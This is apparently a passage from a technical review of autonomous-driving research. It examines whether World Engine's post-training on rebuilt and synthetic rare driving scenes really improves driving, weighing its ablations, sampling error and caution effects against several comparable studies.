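The last two rows assume that training time grows in proportion to the data. *DriveSplat* also used slower GPUs than *World Engine*'s team, which probably makes the reconstruction estimate too high. Even so, post-training may well have needed as much computing as doubling the data, or several times more. The project page's claim that post-training takes little computing holds when compared with the extrapolated 14-fold increase in data, but is doubtful when compared with the doubling that the team measured.

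More pre-training data, however, means paying for more cars, drivers and labelling as well as computing, while post-training reuses recordings the developer has already paid for. The developer can reuse each 3D scene for the next model and for testing. Reconstruction may also get cheaper, because *Instant NuRec* produces the same kind of editable scene with a single pass through a trained network, where older methods optimise every clip separately.

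### Repeating the experiment

There is no known outside replication of the scaling experiment. Part of it would be easy to repeat, because the team has released its code and data, including the 3D test scenes. Running all 288 scenes with both replayed and reactive traffic takes about 25 minutes on eight GPUs.

The main obstacle is that outsiders can't rerun the curve from the released weights, because OpenDriveLab's data page lists only one complete driving model, the base model trained on half of navtrain. For a model trained on all of navtrain, the release includes only the perception part, which recognises objects and road layout. Perception took 164 of the 179 hours of pre-training, so training the missing planning part should take 15 to 30 hours on eight GPUs.

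An outside group with that model could publish an exact success rate for twice the data. Training the model several times from different random starting points would show how much its score varies between runs. Giving it the same reward on recorded scenes would show whether the larger dataset catches up once both routes use a reward.

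## Which parts of the post-training produced the gain?

The post-training in *World Engine* combines scenes in which the base model failed, a reward, practice in rendered simulation, and computer-generated changes to the traffic. The paper also tests five reduced versions, which help to separate their effects. Applying a reward to recorded failures improved the model's single plans without any synthetic scenes. Clear closed-loop gains appeared only when the model trained on simulated scenes, and it is uncertain how much the generated traffic contributed to those gains.

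### Six versions of one base model

All six post-trained models start from the network pre-trained on half of navtrain. In the table, logs are recordings of real driving, and rollouts are simulated drives through rebuilt scenes. Synthetic replays are rendered scenes that repeat recorded behaviour, though *World Engine* doesn't explain in detail how the team made them. The last three columns come from the closed-loop test on the 288 rare scenes.

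| Model | Open-loop PDMS, common scenes | Open-loop PDMS, rare scenes | Success rate (%) | Progress | Closed-loop PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.64 | 47.14 | 73.66 | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| Imitation on rare logs | 87.50 | 52.55 | 74.51 | 47.59 | 61.87 |
| Reward on common logs | 87.69 | 49.36 | 69.63 | 51.02 | 60.21 |
| Reward on rare logs | 88.51 | 59.20 | 73.35 | 51.86 | 62.78 |
| Reward on rare synthetic replays | 82.61 | 62.69 | 87.20 | 32.49 | 63.22 |
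| Reward on rare rollouts, no behaviour world model | 88.53 | 61.88 | 77.96 | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| Full World Engine | 88.95 | 59.83 | 88.89 | 47.66 | 70.12 |

With 288 scenes, two success rates near 75% must differ by about 7 points before the choice of test scenes becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap. Near 88%, a difference of about 5 points is enough. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

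The models also differ in ways their names don't show. The *AlgEngine Configuration Guide*, which documents the training settings in the team's released code, lists separate data sources, filters and loss settings for each model. It also states that its reward settings are not fully stabilised, so the published models may have been trained with somewhat different ones.

### Recorded failures and a reward

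On rare scenes in the open-loop test, both the choice of training scenes and the reward helped. Training with the reward on common logs raised the score by only 2.2 points. Imitating the human drivers on rare logs raised it by 5.4 points, and using the reward on rare logs raised it by 12.1. The full method gained 12.7 points, so using the reward on these recorded failures accounted for nearly all of the open-loop improvement.

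The common-log and rare-log runs differ in how the model is trained as well as in their scenes. According to the *AlgEngine Configuration Guide*, the common-log run leaves out every failure scene. The rare-log run mixes failure scenes with ordinary ones and switches off imitation on the failures, so the model learns only from the reward there. Part of the rare-log model's advantage may therefore come from no longer copying the human path in failure scenes.

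None of the log-based models improved the closed-loop success rate by as much as a point. The rate was 74.51% after imitation on rare logs, 73.35% after training with the reward on rare logs and 69.63% after training with the reward on common logs. *World Engine* treats the low figure for common logs as evidence that developers need to search for failures. That figure is 4 points below the base model's, which is within sampling error, although OpenDriveLab's early version of the table has a drop of 9 points. The common-log model also scored about 4 points higher on progress than the base model, so its closed-loop PDMS hardly changed. It may have driven more assertively because the reward gives progress as much weight as the safety margin, and ordinary scenes offer few chances to lose points through a collision.

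The gap between open-loop and closed-loop results fits the theory of compounding errors. Training on recorded scenes can correct the model's first plan, but does not train it to recover from positions it reaches only through its own mistakes.

This explanation assumes that the log-based models never drove in simulation, which isn't entirely clear. The team has described all its reward-based runs as closed-loop reinforcement learning, but *World Engine* refers to "fixed rare logs". The released files fit the paper's wording better. The settings for these runs load recordings rather than simulated drives, and OpenDriveLab's data page lists PDM scores computed in advance for navtrain. A plan could then be rewarded without the scene continuing from where the plan led.

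### Adding simulated drives

The rollouts supply the missing positions. The folder names in the *AlgEngine Configuration Guide* suggest that the base model drove through rebuilt collision scenes and the team stored the results for later training. The settings also imply that the recorded failures stayed in the training mix. Moving from the rare-log setup to the one with rollouts but no behaviour world model therefore mainly adds simulated drives to data the model already had.

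All three closed-loop measures rose, with gains of 4.6 points in success rate, 4.9 in progress and 4.6 in PDMS. None of these gains is large enough to rule out sampling error, but the early table has the same order, with gains of 10.8 points in success rate and 5.7 in PDMS. Faster driving usually makes collisions harder to avoid, so a model that covers more distance without failing more often has probably improved.

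The reward settings might also have differed. The guide suggests a reward weight of 1.0 for recorded scenes and 0.01 for simulated ones, with more weight for simulated scenes on a term that keeps the model from converging on a few paths. If the team followed this advice, the gain from simulated drives partly reflects weaker optimisation for reward.

The model trained on synthetic replays had a high success rate, 87.20%, but covered only 32% of the distance that the human drivers did, compared with 47% for the base model. Its score on common scenes fell to 82.61, and it was the only post-trained model that got worse at ordinary driving. *World Engine* acknowledges that the success rate alone makes this model look better than it is.

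The paper attributes the rollout model's better balance to interactive experience, but the released settings point to other possible causes. They exclude real failure scenes from the replay run and filter its simulated data differently. They also label the rollout folders "NR", the paper's abbreviation for non-reactive traffic. If the published runs used the same data, the other cars did not respond to the ego vehicle in the rollouts either. The rollouts could still teach the model the consequences of its own steering and braking, but not how other drivers react to it.

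### The full method against the replays

The full method's success rate is only 1.7 points higher than the replay model's, a difference of about five scenes, and the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +7 points. Testing both models on the same scenes could make the comparison more precise, but not enough to show a clear difference. If the full method passed every scene that the replay model passed and five more, the models would differ on only those five. If each of the five were equally likely to favour either model, all of them would favour the same one 1 time in 16, which is too often to count as a clear difference.

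The full method's 88.89% is also the only success rate in the paper's table that corresponds to a whole number of scenes. If the other six rates are averages over several runs, the paper compares a single run of its best method with an average for each alternative.

Closed-loop PDMS separates the two models better. The full method scores 70.12 and the replay model scores 63.22. *World Engine* doesn't publish scores for individual scenes, so the margin of error here is an estimate. If failed episodes score zero and the scores of successful ones have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 12 points.

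Almost all of this advantage comes from progress. The full method scored 15.2 points higher on progress, which makes up five twelfths of the total score, so this accounts for up to 6.3 of the 6.9 points. A developer would clearly prefer the full method because it got much further along the road, though not for safety, since the two models failed about equally often.

### What the generated traffic added

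Adding traffic altered by the behaviour world model raised the success rate from 77.96% to 88.89%. The 95% interval for this 10.9-point gain is about 5 to 17, so the choice of test scenes is unlikely to explain it. But progress fell from 56.74 to 47.66, and closed-loop PDMS, which also counts progress, rose by only 2.8 points. Under the same assumptions as before, the interval for the PDMS gain is about −3 to +9, so the benefit on that measure could be zero.

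The early table makes the contribution harder to determine. The next table shows what share of the full method's gain over the base model the rollouts achieved without the behaviour world model.

| Measure | Share in the early table | Share in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 75% | 28% |
| Closed-loop PDMS | 81% | 69% |

The generated traffic accounts for a quarter of the gain in success rate in one version and almost three quarters in the other. In both versions, most of the gain in PDMS comes from letting the model drive through rebuilt scenes.

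Even the gain in success rate may not come from the generated traffic alone. In the *AlgEngine Configuration Guide*, the run without the behaviour world model uses one set of simulated drives, all from collision scenes. The full method adds three more sets, generated from collisions, departures from the road and the 1% of scenes in which the base model made the least progress. It therefore also trains on more kinds of failure, including leaving the drivable area, which counts as a failure in the test.

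To isolate the effect of the behaviour world model, the team could simulate all three kinds of failure with recorded traffic, train on the same number of frames and compare the result with the full method. Without that run, the table doesn't fully support the claim on the *World Engine* project page that targeted synthesis is the "key driver" of the gains. Rebuilding scenes and driving through them seems to help, but it is less certain that generating new dangerous situations does.

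The measured gain could overstate the improvement in driving for three reasons. *World Engine* doesn't test any of them directly, so the arguments below are inferences from its published figures and settings.

### Getting used to rendered images

The closed-loop test uses the same renderer as the post-training, so a model could do better in the test just by getting used to the renderer's flaws. The table is consistent with this. Training with the reward on rare logs, which are real images, raised the open-loop score on real images by 12 points but left the closed-loop success rate flat. The two models with the highest closed-loop success rates were both trained on rendered scenes.

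But the models trained on rendered scenes also improved on real images, so they must have learned something besides the renderer's quirks. Their open-loop scores on rare scenes range from 59.83 to 62.69, compared with 59.20 for the model trained on rare logs and 47.14 for the base model. Familiarity with the renderer also can't explain why the rollout model's success rate was about 9 points below the replay model's, since both trained on images from the same renderer.

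The *AlgEngine Configuration Guide* also shows that, during post-training, the team froze all the layers that process images and trained only small sets of added parameters in the planning part of the network. The planning layers could learn to interpret the unusual signals that rendered images produce, but the model couldn't get better at recognizing rendered cars or learn to detect a pedestrian that its image layers missed. The failures that post-training corrected were therefore most likely planning failures, which fits the finding by Seyam and colleagues that a driving model had usually detected the car it hit.

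The model may also have learned to brake whenever an image looks rendered. Most rendered scenes in training are dangerous, so this would often earn a good reward. It would also work well in the test, where every rendered scene is a rare one, but it wouldn't help on a real road, where no images are rendered. Training encouraged this shortcut most in the replay model, because it included no real failure scenes. But the replay model's score also fell on real images of common scenes, so the shortcut can't fully explain its poor progress.

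Two experiments could measure these effects. The team could render the 288 test scenes from the recorded positions and compare each model's single plans on the real and rendered versions. If the base model did much worse on the rendered images and the post-trained model didn't, familiarity with rendered images would explain part of the gain. The team could also run the closed-loop test on common scenes. A model that has learned to drive cautiously whenever images look rendered would drive too slowly there, even though it makes good progress when planning from real images.

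### A reward that resembles the score

Because the reward closely resembles PDMS, post-training could raise the scores by exploiting details of the formula, such as the rule that only at-fault collisions count.

On rare scenes, the model trained with the reward scored 6.7 points higher in open-loop tests than the model trained by imitation, but their closed-loop success rates were about the same. This gives some support to the idea that at least part of the open-loop advantage comes from choosing plans that suit the scoring formula.

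Training with the reward on common logs raised the score on common scenes by 2.1 points, but imitation on rare logs raised it by 1.9 with no reward. Further training on recorded logs may explain most of both increases, which weakens the evidence that the reward itself helped on these scenes.

The closed-loop results show that a reward close to the metric was not sufficient to produce the gain. Five models were trained with this reward, but the two trained only on logs had success rates no higher than the base model's. The reward may still have been necessary, because the table includes no model trained by imitation on simulated scenes. Such a model might also have improved, since Seyam and colleagues reduced collisions by training a model to imitate computed escape paths.

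It would help to score the existing drives on measures the reward doesn't use, such as all collisions regardless of fault, impact speed, the closest distance to another road user and the extra traffic-rule checks in NAVSIM's second version. If the full method still did better on these measures, the overlap between reward and score would matter much less. The overlap is partly desirable, since a developer wants the model to avoid collisions and stay on the road.

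### Safer, or only slower?

Caution almost certainly explains much of the replay model's result, because its success rate rose by 13.5 points while its progress fell by 14.2. A slower car has more time to react and covers less ground in which something can go wrong. A four-second test may also end before the car reaches the point of conflict.

Caution cannot explain the rollout model's result in the same way, because the model covered more distance than any other and its success rate was no lower than the base model's.

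The full method is harder to judge, because crashes cut short more of the base model's episodes than its own. If failed episodes count as zero progress, the base model covered about 63% of the human distance in its successful episodes, the full method about 54%, the replay model 37% and the rollout model 73%. The full method therefore drove about 15% less far than the base model in successful episodes. The true difference is probably smaller, because a car usually makes some progress before it crashes.

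Between OpenDriveLab's early table and the paper, the replay model's success rate rose sharply and the rollout model's fell, but each model's closed-loop PDMS changed by only about a point. This suggests that one model became more cautious and the other more assertive while their overall quality stayed about the same, though the early table has no progress column to confirm it. The success rate may therefore depend heavily on how cautious a particular run was. Closed-loop PDMS looks more reliable for comparing methods, and on that metric the full method gained about 9 points over the base model in the paper and 10 in the early table.

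PDMS isn't a neutral measure of the trade-off between safety and progress, though. The base model scores only 3 points more than a stationary car can, and the speed of a crash doesn't affect the score. A developer who cares mainly about serious injuries might accept much slower driving for fewer crashes.

On common scenes, the full method has the highest open-loop PDMS of all seven models. That score includes progress, so the model doesn't seem overly cautious in ordinary traffic when it plans from real images. The *World Engine* project page concludes that general driving competence did not suffer. But the team tested common scenes only with single plans, which wouldn't reveal whether the car brakes unnecessarily every few seconds over a longer drive.

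The missing control is a comparison of the models at equal assertiveness. Baniodeh and colleagues matched their models' assertiveness before counting failures. An outside group could test this with the released base model by shortening each planned path by 15%, so that the car follows the same route more slowly, and rerunning the 288 scenes. The full method failed in 44 fewer scenes than the base model. If slowing the base model removed only a few failures, caution would explain little of the gain, but if it removed 30 or 40, most of the gain in success rate would be available without post-training.

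## Do other studies of post-training on synthetic edge cases find similar gains?

Other teams have found gains as large as *World Engine*'s, but also much smaller ones. *World Engine*'s post-training removed 58% of the base model's failures in rare scenes. In four other studies that post-trained existing models on synthetic dangerous scenes, the reduction ranged from 2% to 89%.

### Large gains from 50 scenes

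Seyam and colleagues post-trained two public camera-based models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on 50 scenes each. Every scene contained an attack optimised against that model, and the model learned to imitate a computed escape path. The team repeated each model's 50 scenes eight times and mixed them with ordinary nuScenes recordings, so the attack scenes made up about 14% of the training samples. On NeuroNCAP, the closed-loop test that puts another car in the ego vehicle's way, the collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive.

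The figures after post-training are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.8 points for SparseDrive and 4.6 for DiffusionDrive. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 14 to 18 points for SparseDrive and 7 to 30 for DiffusionDrive. Variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain either gain, but the size of DiffusionDrive's gain is uncertain.

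The team also trained both models on 50 scenes from each of several other sources. The table shows the resulting collision rates.

| Training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None (the released model) | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Ego vehicle displaced from its path, no added threat | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Another car passes close by, recorded path as the answer | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
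| Attacks optimised against the other model | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks optimised against this model | 12.2% | 19.2% |

SparseDrive improved with every kind of scene, and scripted cars alone gave it almost two thirds of the full gain. DiffusionDrive needed attacks designed against it for most of its gain. After training on scripted scenes paired with computed escape paths, its collision rate was 30.8%, the same as after training on attacks against SparseDrive. About 7 points of its 18-point gain therefore came from scripted threats with good escape paths, and almost 12 came from aiming the attacks at its own weaknesses.

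No run continued training on ordinary nuScenes recordings alone, so the benefit of extra training alone isn't known. It is probably small, because training DiffusionDrive on the close passes with the same settings did not improve on the released model.

Ordinary driving changed little in open-loop tests on nuScenes. SparseDrive's average distance from the human path rose from 0.61 to 0.67 metres, while DiffusionDrive's hardly changed, and both models' collision rates stayed below 0.1%. But neither these single-plan tests nor NeuroNCAP's collision rate would reliably reveal unnecessary braking.

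### Why one model improved and another barely did

Theocharous and colleagues also post-trained SparseDrive and tested it on NeuroNCAP. They combined 100 of their crossing and head-on scenes with 100 ordinary nuScenes scenes. The collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%.

Before post-training, SparseDrive collided almost twice as often in the tests by Theocharous and colleagues as in those by Seyam and colleagues. Post-training lowered the rate to about what Seyam's team had measured before post-training. The gap between the teams' results was largest in scenes with a stationary car. SparseDrive hit the car in 56% of these runs in the tests by Theocharous's team, but scored 4.94 out of 5 in this category in the tests by Seyam's team, which implies very few collisions. The teams must have set up the model or the test differently. Half of the improvement that Theocharous's team found came from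 scenes with stationary cars, so their post-training may partly have corrected a weakness that the other setup didn't have.

Their result is also less precise than 2,000 test episodes per model would suggest, because the episodes were 100 random variations of each of 20 scenario combinations. The team trained for five passes through the data but reported the model from the second, when closed-loop results peaked. If the team used the test episodes to make this choice, 28.2% is somewhat optimistic. Post-training also made the model plan less like a human driver on ordinary recordings. Its planned position after three seconds was 1.62 metres from the human driver's, up from 0.95.

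UniAD, another public camera-based model, barely benefited from the same generated scenes, with its collision rate falling from 66.7% to 65.2%. It hit stationary cars less often but hit oncoming and crossing cars slightly more often.

One possible reason, which Theocharous and colleagues treat as a hypothesis, is how they adapted the two models. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed list of candidate paths, and they added nine evasive paths to the original 18. UniAD has no such list, so it had to learn the new manoeuvres through changes to its existing parameters. Adding the paths to SparseDrive without training raised its collision rate to 57.0%, so the paths alone didn't produce the gain. But the team didn't report training the original 18-path version on the generated scenes, which would show whether the new paths were necessary.

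UniAD's open-loop results suggest another reason. On 20 generated scenes that the team kept out of training, the original UniAD's planned position after one second was on average 7.2 metres from the computed safe path. Even the hardest braking changes a car's position by only about 4 metres in the first second, so a failure to brake can't explain this error. The original model may have had trouble with the generated data itself. Post-training cut the error to 0.6 metres, but much of that improvement may have come from adapting to generated data, which wouldn't help on NeuroNCAP's differently rendered images.

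### A small gain against a stricter control

Zeng and colleagues post-trained Diffusion Planner, a map-based model already trained on nuPlan. They mainly compared the result with a replay-only control, which was the same model trained further on nuPlan recordings with no new scenes. Unlike a comparison with the original model, this separates the effect of the generated scenes from any benefit of longer training.

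In the main run, 1,121 generated highway scenes, in which a car cut in or the car ahead braked suddenly, made up a ninth of the training samples. The team then tested the models on 616 scenes from the same generator, drawn from separate recording periods or maps. The replay-only model caused a collision or left the road in 36.8% of the test scenes, compared with 34.0% for the model also trained on generated scenes. Both figures are averages over three training runs, and the reported interval for the reduction is 1.0 to 4.2 percentage points.

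The replay-only model's score is probably too low because of how the team chose the test scenes. The team kept scenes in which either that model or the original one failed or came within 4.6 metres of the attacking car, and some of those failures were due to chance.

Another control avoids this problem. The team trained a model on the same 1,121 scenes without the generated attacks, and it failed in 40.5% of the test scenes. The model trained on the attacks failed 6.5 percentage points less often (interval 4.5 to 9.4). The attacks and the responses to them therefore helped, while extra highway scenes alone did not.

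How much the synthetic cases helped depended heavily on the response the model learned to imitate. By default, the ego vehicle changes its path just enough to avoid the danger and typically gets within 0.84 seconds of the car ahead. When the team required a gap of 1.5 seconds in response to the same attacks, failures fell to 26.7%.

| Scenes added to the nuPlan recordings | Failures, same generator | Failures, second generator | Change in progress without an attack |
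|---|---|---|---|
| None (replay only) | 36.8% | 55.3% | – |
| Scenes without the attacks | 40.5% | 57.7% | +1.3 points |
| Attacks, default response | 34.0% | 53.4% | −1.1 points |
| Attacks, 1.5-second gap | 26.7% | 46.5% | −3.7 points |
| Harder attacks, 1.5-second gap | 24.2% | 43.1% | −4.2 points |
| Hand-written attack formula, 1.5-second gap | 21.7% | 42.5% | −4.5 points |

Progress is the distance covered as a percentage of the human driver's distance. The last column compares it with the replay-only model's progress, using the scenes from the main test without the attacks. The second generator is a retuned version of the hand-written formula, applied to the same starting scenes.

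The models that failed least also drove most cautiously. The drawback seems modest, since the 1.5-second gap prevented about a quarter of the failures and reduced progress by less than 4 points. On 60 ordinary nuPlan drives, progress changed by no more than a point and the failure rate stayed the same, although 60 drives are too few to detect a small increase in failures.

### Repeated rounds with a check for excessive caution

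Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, post-trained two driving models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, to deal with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Both are vision-language-action models, networks that take in images and text and output actions, here a driving path. The team built a check for excessive caution into both training and testing.

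The team rebuilt nuScenes scenes in 3D and inserted the parked vehicle and the pedestrian. They trained the model to imitate the path of a rule-based driver, which slows to 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h) before passing the parked vehicle and brakes half a second after the pedestrian becomes visible. Each dangerous scene is paired with a control that has the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian, and there the driver keeps going.

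After each round of training, the team retested the model and generated more scenes at the difficulty levels where it failed most. Over five rounds, the team generated 2,100 dangerous scenes and as many controls. Ordinary recordings made up 80% of the training samples.

In open-loop tests, post-training raised the share of plans without a collision in the critical seconds from 26% to 58% for AutoVLA and from 39% to 77% for ReCogDrive (each figure has a 95% interval of about ±4 points). But when AutoVLA drove by itself in simulation, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of episodes, up from 36% before post-training, because it had been trained only on positions that the rule-based driver reached.

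Two further rounds, run closed-loop, corrected this. They followed DAgger, with the rule-based driver as the expert that corrects the model's own driving. AutoVLA's collision rate fell to 12%. ReCogDrive's fell from 44% originally to 10% after the open-loop rounds and 5% after the closed-loop rounds. No stage of training used a reward.

Luo and colleagues highlight a 56-point rise in the share of episodes in which AutoVLA passed the pedestrian safely, but they measure it from the version that the open-loop rounds had made worse. Compared with the original model, the share rose by 19 points, from 60% to 79%. ReCogDrive's share rose far more, from 15% to 86%.

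When the team left the paired controls out of ReCogDrive's training, the share of collision-free plans rose from 75% to 94%, but the model learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there. In scenes without a pedestrian, its plans covered only 22% of the rule-based driver's distance, down from 67%. The team's measure of unnecessary braking rose only to 5%, within its own limit of 10%, so distance covered was the more useful measure for detecting the problem.

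Even these controls don't detect some excessive caution, because the tests measure progress against the rule-based driver, which slows to 14 km/h for the parked vehicle whether or not a pedestrian appears. Both models learned mainly to slow down in advance. Once the pedestrian appeared, AutoVLA braked harder in only 12% of scene pairs and ReCogDrive in only 19%. Slowing down near a blocked view is sensible, but doing so beside every parked vehicle would make city driving very slow.

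Repeating the training mattered less than choosing the scenes well. ReCogDrive made about three quarters of its open-loop gain in the first round. With equal training time, 68% of plans were free of collisions after a single stage, and 69% after several rounds on randomly chosen scenes. Choosing scenes by their latest failure rates raised this to 75%. The team also kept a new version of the model only if it did better on a separate set of development scenes. Without this rule, a fourth round lowered ReCogDrive's result from 75% to 70%. *World Engine*'s second round was also unstable, and a similar rule would at least have discarded a bad update.

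A second skill was harder to add. When the team trained the original AutoVLA model to stop at stop signs, it stopped correctly in 90% of test approaches. The version already trained on pedestrians reached 60% after stop-sign training, and its pedestrian results fell by only a point. The stopping percentages are rough because the test has just ten independent approaches.

The team also tested ReCogDrive in a van on a closed track with a pedestrian dummy. The original model passed safely in one of five trials, and the version from the open-loop rounds did so in four of five. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about a fifth of the time. The version from the closed-loop rounds, which had done best in simulation, passed safely in only two of five.

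### What a reward adds

*World Engine* trained with a reward, while these four studies all used imitation. A 2022 Waymo study by Lu and colleagues was an early case for adding a reward, which cut failures in the hardest 1% of segments by more than half.

The reward also made the failure rate vary less with scene difficulty. The standard deviation across difficulty levels was 1.29 points for plain imitation and 0.37 with the reward.

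Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the human examples and the reward both guide the model in familiar situations, while the model relies mostly on the reward in situations that the recordings don't cover. Adding the reward also made it less risky to train on a narrow selection of scenes. Unlike a model trained only by imitation, the model with a reward still performed well when it trained on just the hardest 1% of segments.

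In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar combination to a camera-based model. They selected recordings of risky, dense traffic, rebuilt each one with 3D Gaussian Splatting, and let the model drive through them. The episode ended with a penalty if the model hit a moving road user, hit anything else, or strayed too far from the human driver's path or heading. The penalty for hitting a moving road user affected only how the model learned to control its speed, while the other three affected its steering. The team alternated this training with imitation of real recordings to keep the driving human-like.

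Gao and colleagues report a collision rate three times lower than that of imitation-based methods in rebuilt scenes that their model had not trained on. Differences between the networks may explain part of the gap. The other cars repeated their recorded motion, so the result supports practising in rebuilt versions of real dangerous scenes, but the study did not test inventing new behaviour for other drivers. In *World Engine*, too, much of the gain in the overall driving score came from simulated drives without generated traffic.

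### What explains the spread?

The table ranks the closed-loop results of the four imitation studies by relative reduction in failures. A failure is a pedestrian collision in the first two rows, a collision in NeuroNCAP for SparseDrive, DiffusionDrive and UniAD, and an at-fault collision or leaving the road for Diffusion Planner.

| Model and training scenes | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
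| ReCogDrive, hidden pedestrians | 43.6% | 4.9% | 89% |
| AutoVLA, hidden pedestrians | 35.6% | 12.3% | 65% |
| SparseDrive, attacks aimed at the model | 28.0% | 12.2% | 56% |
| DiffusionDrive, attacks aimed at the model | 37.5% | 19.2% | 49% |
| SparseDrive, crossing and head-on threats | 52.7% | 28.2% | 46% |
| Diffusion Planner, harder attacks, 1.5-second gap | 36.8% | 24.2% | 34% |
| Diffusion Planner, default response | 36.8% | 34.0% | 8% |
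| UniAD, crossing and head-on threats | 66.7% | 65.2% | 2% |

The weakness of the base model doesn't explain the ranking, even though a weaker model leaves more failures to correct. UniAD had the most room to improve but improved least. SparseDrive's relative gain was larger in the setup where it started with fewer collisions. Diffusion Planner and DiffusionDrive started at almost the same rate, though on different tests, and one improved far more than the other.

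The largest gains may come from using the same generator for training and testing. Luo and colleagues tested their models on new locations but kept the renderer, the type of danger and the rule-based driver the same as in training, so the models had to learn one narrow skill. But large gains don't require a shared renderer, since SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive improved by about half on NeuroNCAP after training on images from other software.

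The experiment with Diffusion Planner tests more directly whether the gain depends on using the same generator for training and testing. Training on scenes from the retuned formula reduced failures by 4.8 points on the test made with that formula and by 7.0 points on the other test, so the improvement transferred between generators and was no larger when they matched. But both generators started from the same traffic scenes and produced the same two kinds of attack, so this doesn't show that the model would handle a different kind of danger better.

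The number of scenes doesn't explain the spread in results either. Fifty scenes halved DiffusionDrive's collision rate, while 1,121 scenes with the default response barely improved Diffusion Planner. Repeating a small set can make a model worse. When Zeng and colleagues used 101 scenes from another generator and repeated them to fill the same share of training, failures rose to 45.0%.

Imitation and reward training both produced large gains, so a reward isn't essential. No study here compared the two on the same model and synthetic scenes, so it's unclear whether one works better. With imitation, results depended heavily on which answers the model was trained to copy and which positions it started from. Using a longer following distance in the answers more than tripled Diffusion Planner's gain, and training AutoVLA from positions it had reached itself turned its closed-loop loss into a gain.

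These comparisons within a single study are stronger evidence than the ranking across studies. They suggest that post-training works best when the scenes match the model's weaknesses and the answers leave a generous safety margin. That margin is also a reason for caution about the largest gains, because much of the improvement in ReCogDrive and Diffusion Planner comes from careful driving before any threat appears. NeuroNCAP's collision rates can't show whether the same is true of SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive.

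### The missing comparison with more real driving

None of the studies that used synthetic or rebuilt scenes tested adding more human driving data as an alternative. Several mixed real recordings into post-training, but mainly to keep ordinary driving from getting worse. The alternatives that Seyam and colleagues tested were all synthetic.

The scenes without attacks in the Diffusion Planner experiment don't provide such a comparison, because the ego vehicle's path in them normally comes from Diffusion Planner itself. The model was imitating its own plans, so the rise in failures to 40.5% doesn't show that more human driving would be useless or harmful.

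Lu and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of more real data. In their experiments, training on sixteen times as much driving did not make up for poorer data selection and a weaker training signal. But all of their scenes came from real recordings, so they did not test whether synthetic scenes work better than real ones.

A company with a fleet could run a direct test. The 50 scenes used to train each model in the study by Seyam and colleagues last about four and a half minutes in total. They cite an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time. At that rate, capturing four and a half minutes of real safety-critical interactions would take at least 250 hours of recording. That is twice the camera data in nuPlan, but a fleet of 100 cars could record it in less than three hours. Few of the recorded events would be as close to a collision as the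 generated attacks, and none would be designed to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. A fair test would therefore also need a larger set of real scenes, selected by running the base model on them and keeping those in which it fails.

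## Does it work as well to mix synthetic scenes into the main training run?

Developers can also skip the separate post-training stage and train a new model on real and synthetic scenes together. In four studies of this approach, the synthetic scenes improved nearly every model. It is unclear whether this works as well as post-training, because no known experiment has compared adding the same synthetic scenes during pre-training with adding them afterwards.

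### Practice from positions the human driver never reached

In SimScale, Tian and colleagues use synthetic scenes to deal with covariate shift, a model's drift away from recorded positions. They start with a navtrain scene rebuilt in 3D and replace the human driver's next four seconds with a different path, taken from a list of 16,384 typical ones. The new endpoint can be up to 20 metres ahead of or behind the human's and up to 2 metres to the side, with a heading that differs by up to 20 degrees. The software drops paths that crash or leave the road and spreads the remaining endpoints over a grid. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they respond to the new path.

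After those four seconds, the ego vehicle might be a metre off its line and too close to the car ahead. The software then computes a path for the next four seconds, called a pseudo-expert path, and renders the camera images. The model learns to produce this path from these images.

Tian and colleagues compare two kinds of pseudo-expert. The recovery method searches 103,288 recorded human paths for one that fits the car's current speed and ends close to where the human driver was at that moment. The planner method uses PDM-Closed, which doesn't have to return to the human's route. The team keeps a path from either method only if it scores perfectly on every part of EPDMS except progress.

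That filter excludes near misses and hard braking. The scenes also include no drivers steered into the ego vehicle's path, so they mainly teach a model to recover from a poor position. They are milder than the adversarial scenes in *World Engine*'s post-training.

The team generated 147,000 scenes with recovery paths and 237,000 with planner paths, and trained each model from scratch on a random mix of real and synthetic scenes. LTF outputs a single path, DiffusionDrive can produce several different ones, and GTRS-Dense scores a fixed list of candidates. The table shows EPDMS on navhard, the difficult two-stage test.

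| Model | Real scenes only | With recovery paths | With planner paths | With reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 | – |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 | – |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller network | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger network | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 48.0 |

On navtest, which contains more ordinary driving, the best version of each model gained between 0.8 and 2.9 points. The models trained on more scenes also received more updates, but Tian and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, so longer training probably doesn't explain the gains.

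Familiarity with rendered images may explain some of the gains. All four models improved more in navhard's second stage, which uses rendered images, than in its first, which uses real ones. DiffusionDrive gained 6.3 points in the second stage and 0.8 in the first. Training from displaced positions would produce the same pattern, since the second stage starts from such positions. The models also improved on navtest, where every image is real, so they learned more than the renderer's quirks.

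In the second stage, GTRS-Dense with the smaller network improved its score for staying on the road from 88.6 to 92.7 and its score for avoiding collisions from 92.8 to 94.3. Its progress score also rose, from 55.9 to 80.2, so excessive caution doesn't explain the gains. With planner paths, LTF collided less but left the road slightly more often.

The synthetic scenes also made some driving less comfortable. DiffusionDrive's score on EPDMS's additional comfort check fell from 72.8 to 31.9 in the second stage. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to PDM-Closed, which itself scores only 25.4 on that check.

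### Does the model need a path to imitate?

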